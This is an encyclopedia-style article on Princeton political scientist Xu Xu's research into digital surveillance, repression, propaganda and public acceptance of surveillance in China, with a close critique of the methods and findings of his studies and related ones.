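# Xu Xu: career and research on digital authoritarianism in China

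## Career, collaborators and central questions

Xu Xu is a political scientist at Princeton University who studies digital authoritarianism, an authoritarian government's use of digital technology to monitor, repress, censor or persuade its population. Most of his research is about China. He has written on how the Golden Shield Project, the Chinese police's digital surveillance system, changed what local governments do, and on why many Chinese citizens accept surveillance and the punishment of dissidents. In 2026 he and Jennifer Pan of Stanford University published a study of political censorship in Chinese large language models, the software behind chatbots. In most of this work, he studies either what an authoritarian government does with better information about its citizens or how citizens react to being watched.

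Xu trained at Pennsylvania State University. Xun Cao, a professor there who became a frequent co-author, chaired his master's committee, according to *Curriculum Vitae for Xun Cao* (2022). Xu received his doctorate in political science in 2019. His dissertation, *Authoritarian Control in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, won the 2020 best dissertation award from the American Political Science Association's section on information technology and politics, according to APSA's *Information Technology and Politics Section Award Recipients*. ScholarLink's online directory entry, *Dr. Xu Xu*, also lists a 2019 graduate research award from Penn State.

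He was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford from 2020 to 2021. The biographies for his talks at Rutgers University in 2022 and Stanford in 2023 list no position between his doctorate and this fellowship. He then moved to Princeton, where he holds a joint appointment in the Department of Politics and the School of Public and International Affairs, and was an assistant professor as of May 2025. His book, which has the same title as his dissertation, was still in progress in November 2023, when the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) announced his seminar, *How Digital Surveillance Justifies Massive Lockdowns in China During COVID-19* (2023).

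### Repression, co-optation and hidden opinions

Much of this research takes its terms from Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, which the *American Journal of Political Science* published online in 2020 with a byline that still lists him as a doctoral candidate. He writes that dictators use repression and co-optation to control the citizens they exclude from power. Repression subdues opposition by force or violence, while co-optation gives a group of citizens benefits in exchange for political support.

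A government can aim repression or co-optation narrowly or broadly. Targeted repression is coercion against an identified individual, such as the arrest of a known activist. Nonexclusive co-optation means buying support with benefits open to everyone, such as clinics and schools.

These policies need very different amounts of information. A clinic can win over mild critics even if nobody in the government knows who they are, but an arrest helps the ruler only if the police pick an actual opponent. Citizens hide their opposition out of fear, so the ruler has trouble learning what individuals think. Xu calls this the vertical information problem. He takes the underlying idea from the economist Timur Kuran, whose 1991 work describes how people misrepresent their political preferences when honesty could bring punishment. Democratic leaders can learn about discontent from free speech, a critical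 press and competitive elections. Some dictatorships also hold multiparty elections, though China does not, and Xu argues that their rulers learn much less from them than leaders in a free society learn from theirs.

Concealment also protects the ruler, up to a point, because citizens who hide their opposition from the police also hide it from one another. Each may think they are alone and decide not to protest. Earlier scholarship on information in dictatorships mostly concentrated on this horizontal information problem. If isolation keeps dissidents weak, phones and social media should strengthen them by helping them find each other and coordinate. Xu pointed out that the same conversations leave digital records that a government can collect and analyze. Other scholars had already studied how rulers use the media or elections to learn about grievances and monitor local officials. Xu asked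 what a government does differently once it can identify the particular citizens who strongly oppose it.

### Collaborators

Xu wrote *To Repress or to Co-opt?* alone, but much of his other work is collaborative. In 2019 he published an article in *Environmental Science & Policy* with Cao, who mainly studies environmental politics, and Genia Kostka, a scholar of Chinese politics. The article is about political cycles across Chinese prefectures in PM2.5, the fine-particle air pollution that does the most damage to lungs. The three then studied surveillance in a *Journal of Politics* article on information control and public support for China's social credit systems, which rate or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. Xu and Cao also wrote a separate paper with Zheng Su on why government surveillance has popular support in China.

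The pollution article is one of Xu's few publications not directly connected to surveillance, repression or propaganda. His biographies also list the political economy of development among his research fields, and the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* among the journals that have published his work.

His other main collaborators are at Stanford. Pan is a professor of communication there, and Columbia University's *Jennifer Pan* describes her field as political communication, digital media and authoritarian politics. Yiqing Xu is a political scientist who studies China and statistical methods. In SCCEI's *Meet our Researchers*, he said he builds tools for identifying cause and effect when a randomized experiment is not possible, as is usually the case in research on the effects of police surveillance. Xu Xu thanked him, among others, for comments on the 2020 article. The three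 later wrote *Disguised Repression*, on governments that punish political opponents with charges for nonpolitical crimes.

Yingdan Lu, who studies communication at Northwestern University, joined the three of them for a project on state propaganda. She and Pan had already examined trending videos on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok (Lu and Pan 2022). The larger group studied the platform again using far more data.

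### Decentralized propaganda on Douyin

When most people had a handful of television channels and newspapers, a government that controlled them could put one message in front of nearly everybody. Douyin had over 750 million monthly users in 2023, and its algorithm gives each of them a different feed. In *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* (2025), Lu, Pan and colleagues argue that the familiar tools of information control do not solve the problem of reaching people whose feeds differ. Removing hostile videos does not make anyone watch pro-government ones. If the platform pushes the same well-made patriotic clip at every user, it will appeal to some, but many others will swipe past it or spend less time on the app.

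According to the paper, the Chinese state has responded by changing who makes the propaganda. In a decentralized system, tens of thousands of government workers and insiders produce it, many without media training or professional equipment. The leadership sets guidelines and gives them considerable freedom within those limits. Material also travels in several directions, with local accounts copying central ones and central accounts picking up what local ones have made.

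The government can decentralize propaganda production and still control it, partly for economic reasons. Newspapers and television programs are expensive to produce, so when authoritarian governments handed production to more outlets in the past, they let those outlets earn money in the market. The outlets then competed for audiences and carried less propaganda. A fire station making videos with a smartphone doesn't need that revenue. Its superiors can also see how often it posts and how many likes it gets, so they can rank accounts and punish the idle ones. If the authorities dislike a video that spreads widely, they can quickly find who made it. In Anhui province, for example, internet regulators summoned the operators of several accounts over inappropriate content, including some accounts with the names of local traffic and firefighting services.

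The authors think such a system requires more than social media. A government must also want to reach a broad public, have many people it can mobilize, and have enough central authority to direct them. China meets all three conditions.

To test the argument, the team identified 21,208 accounts with ties to the regime and collected everything they posted between June 1, 2020 and June 1, 2021. After dropping inactive accounts and those with doubtful ties to the state, they had 18,684 accounts and 5.14 million videos, about 275 per account. County-level bodies ran roughly half of the accounts. Central bodies ran only 544 and posted about 6% of the videos.

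The security apparatus had the largest presence of any branch of government, with 6,099 accounts, or 32.6% of the total. State media had 4,510 and propaganda departments 2,144. Nearly two thirds of the accounts therefore belonged to organizations whose traditional job is not media or propaganda. This is probably the paper's most reliable finding, because it depends on little more than reading each account's verification details and counting. If anything, the count is too low, since it misses private contractors and other accounts whose links to the state are not public.

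Thousands of local accounts could be reposting what Beijing sends them, which would not be decentralization, so the authors measured how often local videos matched central ones. They used ViSiL, a neural network that compares two videos frame by frame, takes account of the order of the frames, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. After human checks, they set the threshold for a match at 0.75. On the 244 days they compared, an average of only about 10% of local videos matched a central one. The highest rate, on May 22, 2021, when the agronomist Yuan Longping died, was still below half.

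Videos also appear to have moved from local accounts to central ones. About 31% of the central videos in the comparison had a local match, and in 55% of those cases a local account had posted first. Lu and colleagues call this bottom-up flow the predominant pattern, but that is true only among the matched videos. Videos that had appeared locally first make up about 17% of all the central videos compared. Lu and colleagues note that their method tends to undercount local origins, because they compared the center with each local level separately. However, the order of posting does not prove that one account copied another, since both could have taken a clip from an ordinary user. These numbers are still hard to reconcile with a purely top-down system.

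Classifying the videos by content requires more judgment. Five native Chinese speakers sorted a random sample of 18,571 videos into categories, with an inter-coder reliability (a measure of how much coders agree) of 74%. The paper counts three of the categories as propaganda: the party line, nationalism, and "moral society", which covers good deeds, public virtue and the punishment of bad behavior. One moral society video shows a health worker bowing toward her hometown, where her mother has died, because she would not leave her post to go there. Others show a firefighter in floodwater and a nine-year-old girl carrying a lost toddler to the police. Most videos from local accounts covered subjects like these or practical announcements, while central accounts devoted a larger share of theirs to ideology and nationalism.

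By this classification, nearly 49% of the content was propaganda. Among trending videos from accounts without ties to the regime, compared only for the first half of June 2020, 86% were entertainment or sensational material and less than 1% carried the party line. SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a short summary of the study for general readers, gives these shares for regime accounts: 25% entertainment, 21% moral society, 11% nationalism and 8% party line. The last three add up to 40%, somewhat below the paper's overall figure, and moral society makes up about half of that total.

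The results depend heavily on whether a video about a kind bus driver counts as propaganda. The paper defines propaganda by its intent to influence the public in the regime's favor, and it includes the "moral society" category because such videos seem meant to imply that the regime is responsible for a good society. However, coders cannot observe intent, and this category emerged from the videos themselves, while the others came from earlier research. In 2022, Lu and Pan had concluded that most of the regime-affiliated videos they studied did not fit traditional definitions of propaganda and had nothing to do with the government, the Party or politics. The two studies used different samples, but the broader definition probably accounts for some of the contrast. Official speeches under Xi Jinping have promoted "positive energy" since 2012, which supports the broader definition, since uplifting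 stories from a police account are unlikely to be an accident.

Finally, the team compared audience reactions to videos that central accounts had reposted from local accounts and videos they had produced themselves. The reposted videos drew more likes, comments and reshares. They also contained more propaganda, so the center was not simply borrowing funny clips. The comparison covers only the local videos that central accounts chose to repost, so SCCEI's summary that local government videos outperform central ones is broader than the paper's result. Central staff presumably choose videos that are already doing well, as the system is designed to have them do, so the typical local video may be no more popular than the typical central one.

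Likes and reshares measure attention, but the study has no data on whether viewers came to think better of the government. Lu and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be only part of the purpose, since a viewer who scrolls past many police accounts without liking any of them is still reminded of how large and powerful the state is.

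## Surveillance, repression and welfare spending

In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu argues that a ruler who learns which citizens are committed opponents will arrest more of them and spend less on keeping everyone else content. He divides the regime's critics into radicals, who are more hostile to it and more likely to organize a protest, and moderates, who are usually more numerous. A successful protest needs both, so the ruler can prevent one by removing the radicals or by keeping the moderates at home.

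Because of the vertical information problem, the ruler often cannot tell which critics are radicals. Radicals are expensive to win over, but moderates may settle for a decent pension and a good local school. An uninformed ruler therefore relies on nonexclusive co-optation, which offers such benefits to everyone, although it is expensive and leaves the radicals as hostile as before.

Xu also explains why rulers seldom arrest people indiscriminately or pay off the radicals. Mass repression damages the economy, can bring foreign sanctions and may provoke the uprising it is meant to prevent. A deal with a radical is hard to enforce, because the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed and the radical may take the money and protest later. Selective benefits can also anger the people who get nothing.

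The theory applies to stable dictatorships that do not depend on income from natural resources such as oil. A regime close to collapse may turn to mass violence, and one with oil money can more easily afford to buy off particular groups. Xu thinks the logic extends to dictatorships that hold elections, and he cites Venezuela, where in 2004 the government identified several million voters who had tried to remove Hugo Chávez from office. Their earnings later fell by about 5%. But Venezuela is an oil state, and the example concerns only punishment, so it can't be used to judge whether better information reduces welfare spending.

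Surveillance affects the ruler's choice between welfare and repression by raising the chance of finding a radical. Suppose, using numbers that are not from the article, that a county has ten radicals. Its leaders can prevent protests by detaining all ten or by spending 100 million yuan on welfare, which keeps the moderates at home. Each police investigation costs 2 million yuan and identifies a radical with probability *p*. The police need 1/*p* investigations on average to find one radical, so finding all ten costs 20/*p* million yuan. If *p* is 0.1, the cost is 200 million and welfare is cheaper. If new databases raise *p* to 0.5, the cost drops to 40 million and the leaders switch to arrests. The two policies cost the same when *p* is 0.2.

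Governments do some of both in practice, so Xu predicts a change in degree, with digital surveillance increasing targeted repression and decreasing nonexclusive co-optation. If governments mainly used the information to respond to grievances, welfare spending should instead rise where unrest is likely.

### The Golden Shield Project

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and the central government approved and began funding it in 2001. The first phase gave local police a database with each resident's photo, ID number, address and household members. This database connected to similar ones across the country and to a list of people the police considered a threat to stability. ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports let the police track people on that list.

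A local official in Sichuan told Xu in 2015 how the system works against petitioners, people who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. When a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system notifies police in the petitioner's home area, who send officers to stop the trip. Local systems could also search websites and social media for keywords, and the police could combine IP addresses with the population database to identify and locate anyone who posted sensitive material.

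In the late 2000s the ministry began a second phase, which added street cameras through several programs, including the 3111 Initiative. Facial recognition came later.

Both phases reached some places before others, so Xu could compare counties with and without a completed system. China has about 3,000 counties and urban districts, averaging roughly 500,000 residents each. Their leaders are responsible for local welfare and policing, control much of their own budgets and must keep order to win promotion. Xu therefore treats them as small-scale versions of national rulers.

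### Police spending and political prisoners

His main method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in treated places with the change in untreated ones. If security spending rises by 50% in counties with a new system and by 40% in the others, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points. Comparing only spending levels would be misleading because the counties with the system may always have spent more, and the method removes such permanent differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, but similar trends beforehand make it more plausible.

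The first test uses county budgets from 1994 to 2007. In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefecture-level police bureaus (prefectures are the level above counties) for completing the first phase. Xu infers that the counties in those prefectures had a finished system by 2005 and that the other 280 or so prefectures finished later. After 2005, security spending rose 11.6% more in the early counties than in the rest. The increase doesn't include the cost of the system itself, because the central government paid for most of it and local security budgets exclude it.

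A county under pressure to crack down might finish its system early and also spend more on police. To allow for this, Xu estimated a model that controls for each county's security spending in the previous year, and the estimated effect fell to 3.6%. If one of the two models is correct, the true effect should lie between their estimates, so he treats 3.6% as a lower bound. He also reweighted the untreated counties so that their earlier spending closely matched that of the treated ones, which gave 6.9%. All three estimates cover only two years after completion, because the national yearbooks with these budgets stop in 2007.

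The second test counts political prisoners, because more police spending does not necessarily mean more repression. The data come from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body whose database draws on lists compiled by human rights organizations. Xu used 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. About 82% were for political offenses such as association, speech and spreading information.

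The 3111 Initiative's pilot systems began operating in four cities in 2008, in 22 more cities in 2010 and in another 470 counties and districts in 2012. With the cameras in place, each pilot county had 0.095 more political prisoners a year than the comparison with other counties would predict, or about one more for every ten counties. The average was 0.13 per county per year. Xu says the number almost doubles, which slightly overstates the increase, since 0.095 is 73% of the average.

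The model that accounts for the previous year's arrests gave a similar figure, 0.084. Xu then dropped Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where political arrests are unusually common, and the two models gave 0.109 and 0.042. The increase therefore also appears outside those three regions, but its size there depends heavily on the model.

### Welfare and public services

The same comparisons give more mixed results for benefits. In the table, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

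| Outcome | Estimated difference in surveillance counties | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| *First phase of the Golden Shield* | | |
| Public security spending | +28.8 million yuan | Yes |
| Welfare spending | −30.7 million yuan | Yes |
| Agriculture spending | −9.9 million yuan | Yes |
| Education spending | −4.3 million yuan | No |
| *3111 Initiative* | | |
| Hospital beds | −2.4% | Yes |
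| Welfare centers | +0.6% | No |
| Beds in welfare centers | −0.4% | No |
| Primary school students | +0.6% | No |
| Middle school students | +0.1% | No |
| Grain production | −4.7% | Yes |
| Oil crop production | −10.8% | Yes |
| Cotton production | −12.1% | Only at the 10% level |

When Xu writes that surveillance decreases public goods provision, he means, as he states, that these benefits increased less in surveillance counties than elsewhere. A negative estimate therefore does not mean that a county cut its welfare budget or closed hospital wards.

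The spending figures are the better evidence for his theory. Of the five health, welfare and education services in the camera test, only hospital beds show a clear effect. The null results for students may be weak evidence against the theory, since enrollment depends largely on how many children live in a county. The crop results don't support it strongly either, because farm production, Xu's proxy for local spending on agriculture, also depends on the weather and on how quickly farmland is built on. The yearbooks he used for services have no data on urban districts, which are more than a third of all county-level units, so this test leaves out many of the places where a city camera program would matter most.

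Welfare spending might also grow more slowly simply because the police took a larger share of a limited budget. Xu replies that the reduction in benefits was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so it did not merely fund security. In the illustration above, the leaders also save more on welfare than they spend on arrests. But the 60% figure appears to include education, for which the estimate could easily be due to chance. Without education the difference is about 41%, and the welfare reduction alone is only 7% larger than the security increase. County leaders also have other uses for money, such as big development projects that help their careers, so the two sums would not have to match even if budget pressure were the only cause.

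Another possibility is that surveillance makes government more efficient, so a county can provide the same services for less money. Xu considers this unlikely because the Golden Shield was a police system, and cameras in cities would hardly help officials deliver benefits to farmers.

Another weakness is that the welfare measure includes subsistence allowances, which local governments do not always use as a benefit open to everyone. China Books Review's *Buying time* discusses Jennifer Pan's research on areas that use Dibao, China's minimum-income program, for security purposes. Pan found that people there were no less likely to take part in collective action, and the practice may even have caused a backlash against local governments. Some welfare spending is therefore closer to monitoring or targeted co-optation than to the general benefits in Xu's theory. Xu acknowledges that surveillance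 might help officials direct benefits to particular individuals, which could also affect the welfare budget.

MERICS (2025), a Berlin research institute that studies China, describes a new model of governance that combines digital surveillance with grassroots mobilization and services led by the Communist Party. Xu's spending data end in 2007, and a trade-off that held then need not hold once the same local organizations both help residents and monitor them.

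### Objections and later evidence

Counties did not receive these systems at random. The first test relies on an award for good police work, and an ambitious police bureau might have obtained a bigger budget anyway. In response, Xu points to the similar spending trends before 2006 and the reweighted estimate. His case is stronger for the cameras, because the government spread the pilots fairly evenly across 31 provinces to demonstrate the technology to other counties, and past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose.

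Both measures of repression are also proxies. Local security budgets pay for police, prosecutors and courts, which deal with ordinary crime as well as dissent, and the prisoner lists are incomplete. Xu argues that using both measures reduces the problem and that difference-in-differences removes any underreporting that stays constant within a county. The method would not remove underreporting that changes when the cameras arrive. Xu's theory gives a reason to expect such a change, since he argues that governments want to make repression less visible so that citizens do not hide their views even more. In that case the lists would miss more prisoners in pilot counties, and the true effect would be larger than his estimate.

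The police might also have begun to treat milder critics as radicals once they could read what people wrote online. Xu removed all internet-related arrests, about 10.6% of the sample, and still found a large increase.

Reverse causation is harder to dismiss, because protest may lead a government both to buy surveillance equipment and to arrest more people, even if the equipment has no effect on arrests. Later procurement records show that Chinese localities tend to spend more on digital surveillance after they have had many protests. The protesters' demands seem to make little difference, but spending rises considerably more after violent protests.

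In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern for facial recognition. They matched 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts and found that police purchases rose mainly in the quarter after unrest. The result was similar when they used only the variation in unrest caused by local weather, which affects whether people gather but has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy.

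Xu mainly guards against this problem with a model that controls for earlier repression, which works only if last year's arrests are a good guide to this year's pressure on the police. County-years average 0.13 prisoners, so at least 87% have none, and a county with growing unrest could look the same as a quiet one. The welfare results are harder to explain this way, because Chinese local governments have collected more for social security where large numbers of laid-off workers made unrest more likely. Rising protest should therefore have pushed welfare up.

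*AI-tocracy* also supports Xu's premise that surveillance helps a government prevent unrest. Weather that usually leads to protests had a smaller effect on unrest where police had already acquired more facial recognition technology. Purchases by other public bodies had no such effect, which makes it less likely that local wealth or technological advancement explains the result. Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted toward skilled desk jobs. Xu found higher security spending after the first phase of the Golden Shield, so newer technology may replace some of the officers that the older system needed. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest but not arrests or welfare, so their results do not show whether governments substitute one policy for another.

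Xu's theory depends on identifying people, which a camera alone may not do. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper, examines cameras and facial recognition separately. Its data include 136,330 protests and 8.2 million street-view images, used to locate cameras. Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone was not reliably associated with a city's total. Cameras were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 meters in the most heavily monitored areas, and some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. These findings are associations, but they fit Xu's emphasis on information about individuals. They also suggest that the 3111 cameras would have been much less useful without the databases from the first phase.

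Another difficulty is that the comparison counties were also acquiring surveillance. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* describes waves of programs that sometimes overlapped in place and time. In 2019 alone, nearly a third of Chinese counties bought surveillance equipment, according to ChinaFile research that McGregor (2020) reported in *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash*. Installing cameras in comparison counties shrinks the difference between the two groups, so the method underestimates the effect. If a pilot county joins several programs at once, the estimated effect of the 3111 Initiative may include the effects of the other programs.

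By 2017, pilot and nonpilot counties had about the same average number of political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation. The spread of cameras may also help explain the similarity. ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy* notes that earlier programs focused on cities and that Project Sharp Eyes, launched in 2015, extended coverage to the countryside.

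Xu's standard model assumes that the cameras had the same effect in every place and year, which seems unlikely if the difference had disappeared by 2017. Newer estimators relax that assumption. In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023) used them to reanalyze studies with similar designs from three leading political science journals, including the one that published Xu's article. Yiqing Xu, a coauthor of the paper and a frequent collaborator of Xu Xu, summarizes the results for 49 studies on his *Open Science* page. The new estimates were broadly similar to the old ones but varied a great deal. Many studies lacked evidence for parallel trends, and many had too little statistical power once the researchers allowed for varying effects and possible violations of parallel trends. Xu Xu checked the trends before the cameras arrived and found no difference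 between the groups. But his article is not among the 49 that Chiu and colleagues list, so their project did not test whether his prisoner result holds under the newer methods.

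## Why citizens may accept surveillance and repression

The Golden Shield gave the police better information, but a government that spies on its citizens may anger them. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, had over 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers at its peak, and few other dictatorships came close to that scale. China had about 350 million surveillance cameras by 2018. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu argues that digital surveillance can grow so large partly because people resent it less than they resent informers.

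Xu starts from the idea that people guard their privacy mainly when they sense another person's presence. An informer may be a neighbor, classmate or relative who trades secrets for a job or files a false report to settle a private dispute. People who know this become suspicious of one another and resentful of the government that recruits informers. A server that logs messages gives no such sign of another person, and it doesn't file false reports over private disputes. Xu therefore predicts that digital surveillance does less damage to trust between citizens and to the regime's legitimacy. He expects both digital surveillance and informers to deter protest, because both help the authorities find and punish participants.

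### Informers and servers on campus

In March 2019 Xu tested these predictions on 539 students at two universities in northern and western China. His assistants approached students in dining halls and on campus roads with a paper questionnaire, and about half agreed to fill it in. They read that their university was moving them from a new residence hall to one of its oldest, at the same rent, to make room for more freshmen. They could complain to the Ministry of Education through its online mailbox. More complaints would make success more likely, but the university might interrogate anyone it identified or put a demerit on their record.

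Each student then read one of three endings. In the informer version, the university had promised benefits to some students in the hall, who would secretly report the names of those who complained. In the digital version, the university could identify the students who complained by monitoring online activity through its servers. In the control version, the university did not know who had sent the complaints.

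The main results come from the 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading the ending. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in other students in the hall fell by 1.4 points with informers and 0.6 with digital monitoring, compared with the control group. Approval of the university's general policies and actions, which Xu used to measure legitimacy, fell by 1.4 points with informers but only about 0.3 with digital monitoring, a change that could be due to chance.

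Both kinds of surveillance made students expect fewer others to complain. On average they thought about 44% of the hall would complain, and informers lowered that estimate by about 18 percentage points and digital monitoring by about 16. Digital monitoring also lowered students' own willingness to complain by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 4. The drop with informers was 0.12 and not statistically significant. Xu suggests that this is because the complaint was online, where people can hide what they do from their classmates. He also finds that surveillance discouraged students mainly by changing what they expected others to do, and that lower trust explained little of the effect.

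The scenario partly produced the trust result, because the question asked whether students in the hall could be trusted, and the informer group had just read that some of them were secretly working for the university. The fall in approval is more informative, but it doesn't show that human presence was the cause, because the informer version also included bribery and betrayal, which students may have objected to. The experiment does support the claim that people object more to informers than to monitoring by servers.

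Xu argues that students are a hard test for deterrence, since they are the group most likely to protest. He also notes that Chinese universities are state bodies and sometimes help suppress activists, as several did during a labor dispute in Shenzhen in 2018. The argument about students is reasonable for protest but doesn't apply to legitimacy, because older or rural people may feel differently about digital monitoring. Losing respect for a university over housing is also a much smaller step than losing respect for the Communist Party.

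The groups were small, with 103 students in the informer group and 126 in the digital one. In his regressions, Xu adjusts for similarities within each university, a method that is unreliable with only two universities. He also ran a test that reshuffled the students among the groups 1,000 times, and it confirmed the main results for trust, approval and willingness to complain. The study found no clear difference in how well the two kinds of surveillance deter protest, but it is too small to establish that they deter it equally well.

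An earlier version, Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020), circulated as a working paper. The later manuscript cites research from 2022 but lists no journal and appears still unpublished.

Chinese surveillance also mixes the two kinds that Xu compares, digital and in-person. Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists local jobs such as community public opinion monitors and officers who oversee people who have been released from prison or have joined protests. Someone flagged by a camera or a keyword search will notice a human presence if one of these officers then visits them.

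### The Tianjin explosions

Xu looked for the same pattern outside the campus. On August 12, 2015, explosions at a chemical warehouse in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Surveillance and censorship on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, then rose to about ten times their rate earlier that month. The Chinese General Social Survey happened to be under way nationwide, so Xu could compare internet users interviewed in the two weeks before the explosions with those interviewed in the two weeks after.

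On five-point scales, agreement that the law protects the right to criticize the government publicly fell by 0.72, and agreement that petitions are not obstructed fell by 0.75. Trust in other people barely changed. This matches the experiment, in which digital surveillance discouraged participation and did less harm to trust.

Legitimacy, however, fell by 0.72, which the theory does not predict. Xu attributes this to anger about the accident and the corruption behind it. That is plausible, but the same anger could have lowered people's confidence in free speech and petitioning. To separate the two causes, he checked whether the effects were larger in provinces where more counties had joined the 3111 camera program. The effect on petitioning was reliably larger there. The effect on free speech was also larger, but the difference was not statistically significant.

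The results also depend on how Xu analyzed the data. When he used only one week on each side of the blasts, the estimate for free speech turned positive, but it was too imprecise to mean much. With a different statistical model, the effect on petitioning nearly disappeared. The main estimates for these two questions each rest on fewer than 500 people, and under a quarter of the two-week sample were interviewed after the blasts. The Tianjin test is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment.

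### Social credit and COVID lockdowns

People may also accept surveillance because they don't know what it is for. In surveys, for example, almost 80% of Chinese citizens support the country's social credit systems. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found the strongest approval among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban residents. She concluded that these groups saw the systems as a source of benefits and honest dealing rather than a violation of privacy.

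In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether learning more about social credit would change citizens' support for it. In 2019 they gave 750 students at three elite universities different information about the system. One group read about its use in keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use in repression, such as punishing someone who had criticized the government. A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

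Average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered support by 12%, or about 0.9 points, while learning about public order did not raise it. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. In a separate online survey of 2,028 people, support was higher among those who had learned about social credit from state media.

The repression scenario was realistic, since at least ten local governments had written penalties for petitioners and protesters into their social credit systems, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary of the study. Yet only 2.8% of the 646 state media reports the team read were at all negative, and just one contained a sentence about possible political repression.

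Ignorance can explain only part of the support, though. A drop of 0.9 points from the average still leaves students' support at about 6.6, well above the middle of the scale. Many apparently accepted the system even after reading that it could punish critics. The University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China's social credit system* (2026) describes a newer study by another team, which also finds that opinion depends on media framing and on which behavior the system monitors.

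Surveillance may have increased support for a harsh policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Xu presented this research in a 2023 seminar at Stanford. According to SCCEI's announcement of the seminar, lockdowns lowered trust in the government and the belief that it respected human rights, but the effects varied with how pervasive COVID surveillance was. The researchers used cellphone use as a proxy for surveillance, which is rough because heavy phone users differ from other people in many ways.

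A survey experiment gives clearer evidence of cause. Digital surveillance raised support for lockdowns by making people more likely to believe they had been close to an infected person. Contact tracing seemed to make the danger from an invisible virus more definite. The same surveillance did not make people more willing to accept a crackdown on protests. Xu concludes that surveillance can make coercion seem justified when people are uncertain about a threat to their own safety.

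### Where support runs out

In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025), Dakeng Chen and Jing Vivian Zhan of the Chinese University of Hong Kong studied when people object to surveillance. They ran two online experiments in the spring of 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 respondents. Everyone read that digital technology helps to fight crime and control disease. Some also read that the state uses it to monitor the whole population, to suppress dissent, or both. The examples of suppression came from real cases, such as officials using COVID health codes to stop people from withdrawing their bank savings.

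Respondents then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential areas about 3.30. Support fell to about 2.7 for tracking a phone's location and 2.2, below the scale's midpoint, for analyzing phone use (messages, searches and purchases). Reading about both monitoring and repression lowered support for public cameras by 4%, for location tracking by 11.6% and for analyzing phone use by 12.6%.

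These results complicate Xu's explanation. People dislike phone monitoring even though it involves no visible human intruder, apparently because it intrudes on their private lives and can single them out. The results don't refute his comparison, because Chen and Zhan did not ask about informers, whom people might dislike even more. Xu's students also rated the university, while Chen and Zhan's respondents rated the surveillance itself, and someone can object to a policy without turning against the authority behind it. The "resistance" in the title is only a lower rating in a survey, not an action such as refusing to carry a phone or joining a protest.

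In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), Chen and Zhan combined fieldwork with two national surveys that coincided with the introduction of two pilot surveillance projects. New surveillance made people markedly more compliant with the regime, as they regulated their own behavior and watched one another. The effect faded as they grew used to the surveillance and reassessed the risk of breaking rules, and reinforcing it did not restore the effect. Xu's experiment measured students' reactions within minutes. Although staying away from protests is different from everyday compliance, the deterrence he found might also weaken once students saw how seldom the university punished anyone.

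### Disguised repression

Pan and colleagues define disguised repression as charging dissidents with nonpolitical crimes unrelated to their activism, and blatant repression as charging them with openly political offenses, such as illegal assembly. The distinction depends on the charge, not on whether the public is fooled. Someone may realize that the police went after a critic for political reasons and still believe that the critic evaded taxes.

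A true accusation is more useful to the government than an invented one, which people might disprove. China's high nominal tax rates help because many business owners break the rules, and the authorities can choose whom to prosecute. Building a credible case takes time, so the authors expect governments to reserve this tactic for influential critics. The tactic also requires capable courts that the government can influence and the public trusts.

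In 2022 the team ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their predictions before collecting data. They recruited 1,065 people online, with quotas based on China's urban population. Everyone read criticisms of the government by an unnamed public figure. One group read nothing about punishment, while the others read that the critic had received three years in prison for spreading harmful information, for tax evasion, or for soliciting prostitutes and group sex.

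The table shows how the two nonpolitical charges changed opinions compared with the political one. The figures come from Pan, Xu and Xu's *Online Appendix* (2026). Morality is measured in standard deviations, which show how widely answers vary.

| Outcome | Tax evasion | Soliciting prostitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the critic (1 to 5) | −0.15 (not significant) | −0.41 |
| Belief that the arrest was reasonable (0 to 10) | +1.05 | +1.10 |
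| Willingness to express solidarity online | −10 percentage points | −9 percentage points |
| Perceived morality of the critic | −0.33 | −0.53 |

Only 27% of respondents who read about a charge were willing to express solidarity, so a drop of nine or ten points is large. Respondents who wanted to read more about the critic were also about 25 points less likely to choose to read about the critic's political activity rather than personal life. The morality result supports the paper's explanation that these charges work by damaging a dissident's moral standing, although only about a third of the sample answered the morality question.

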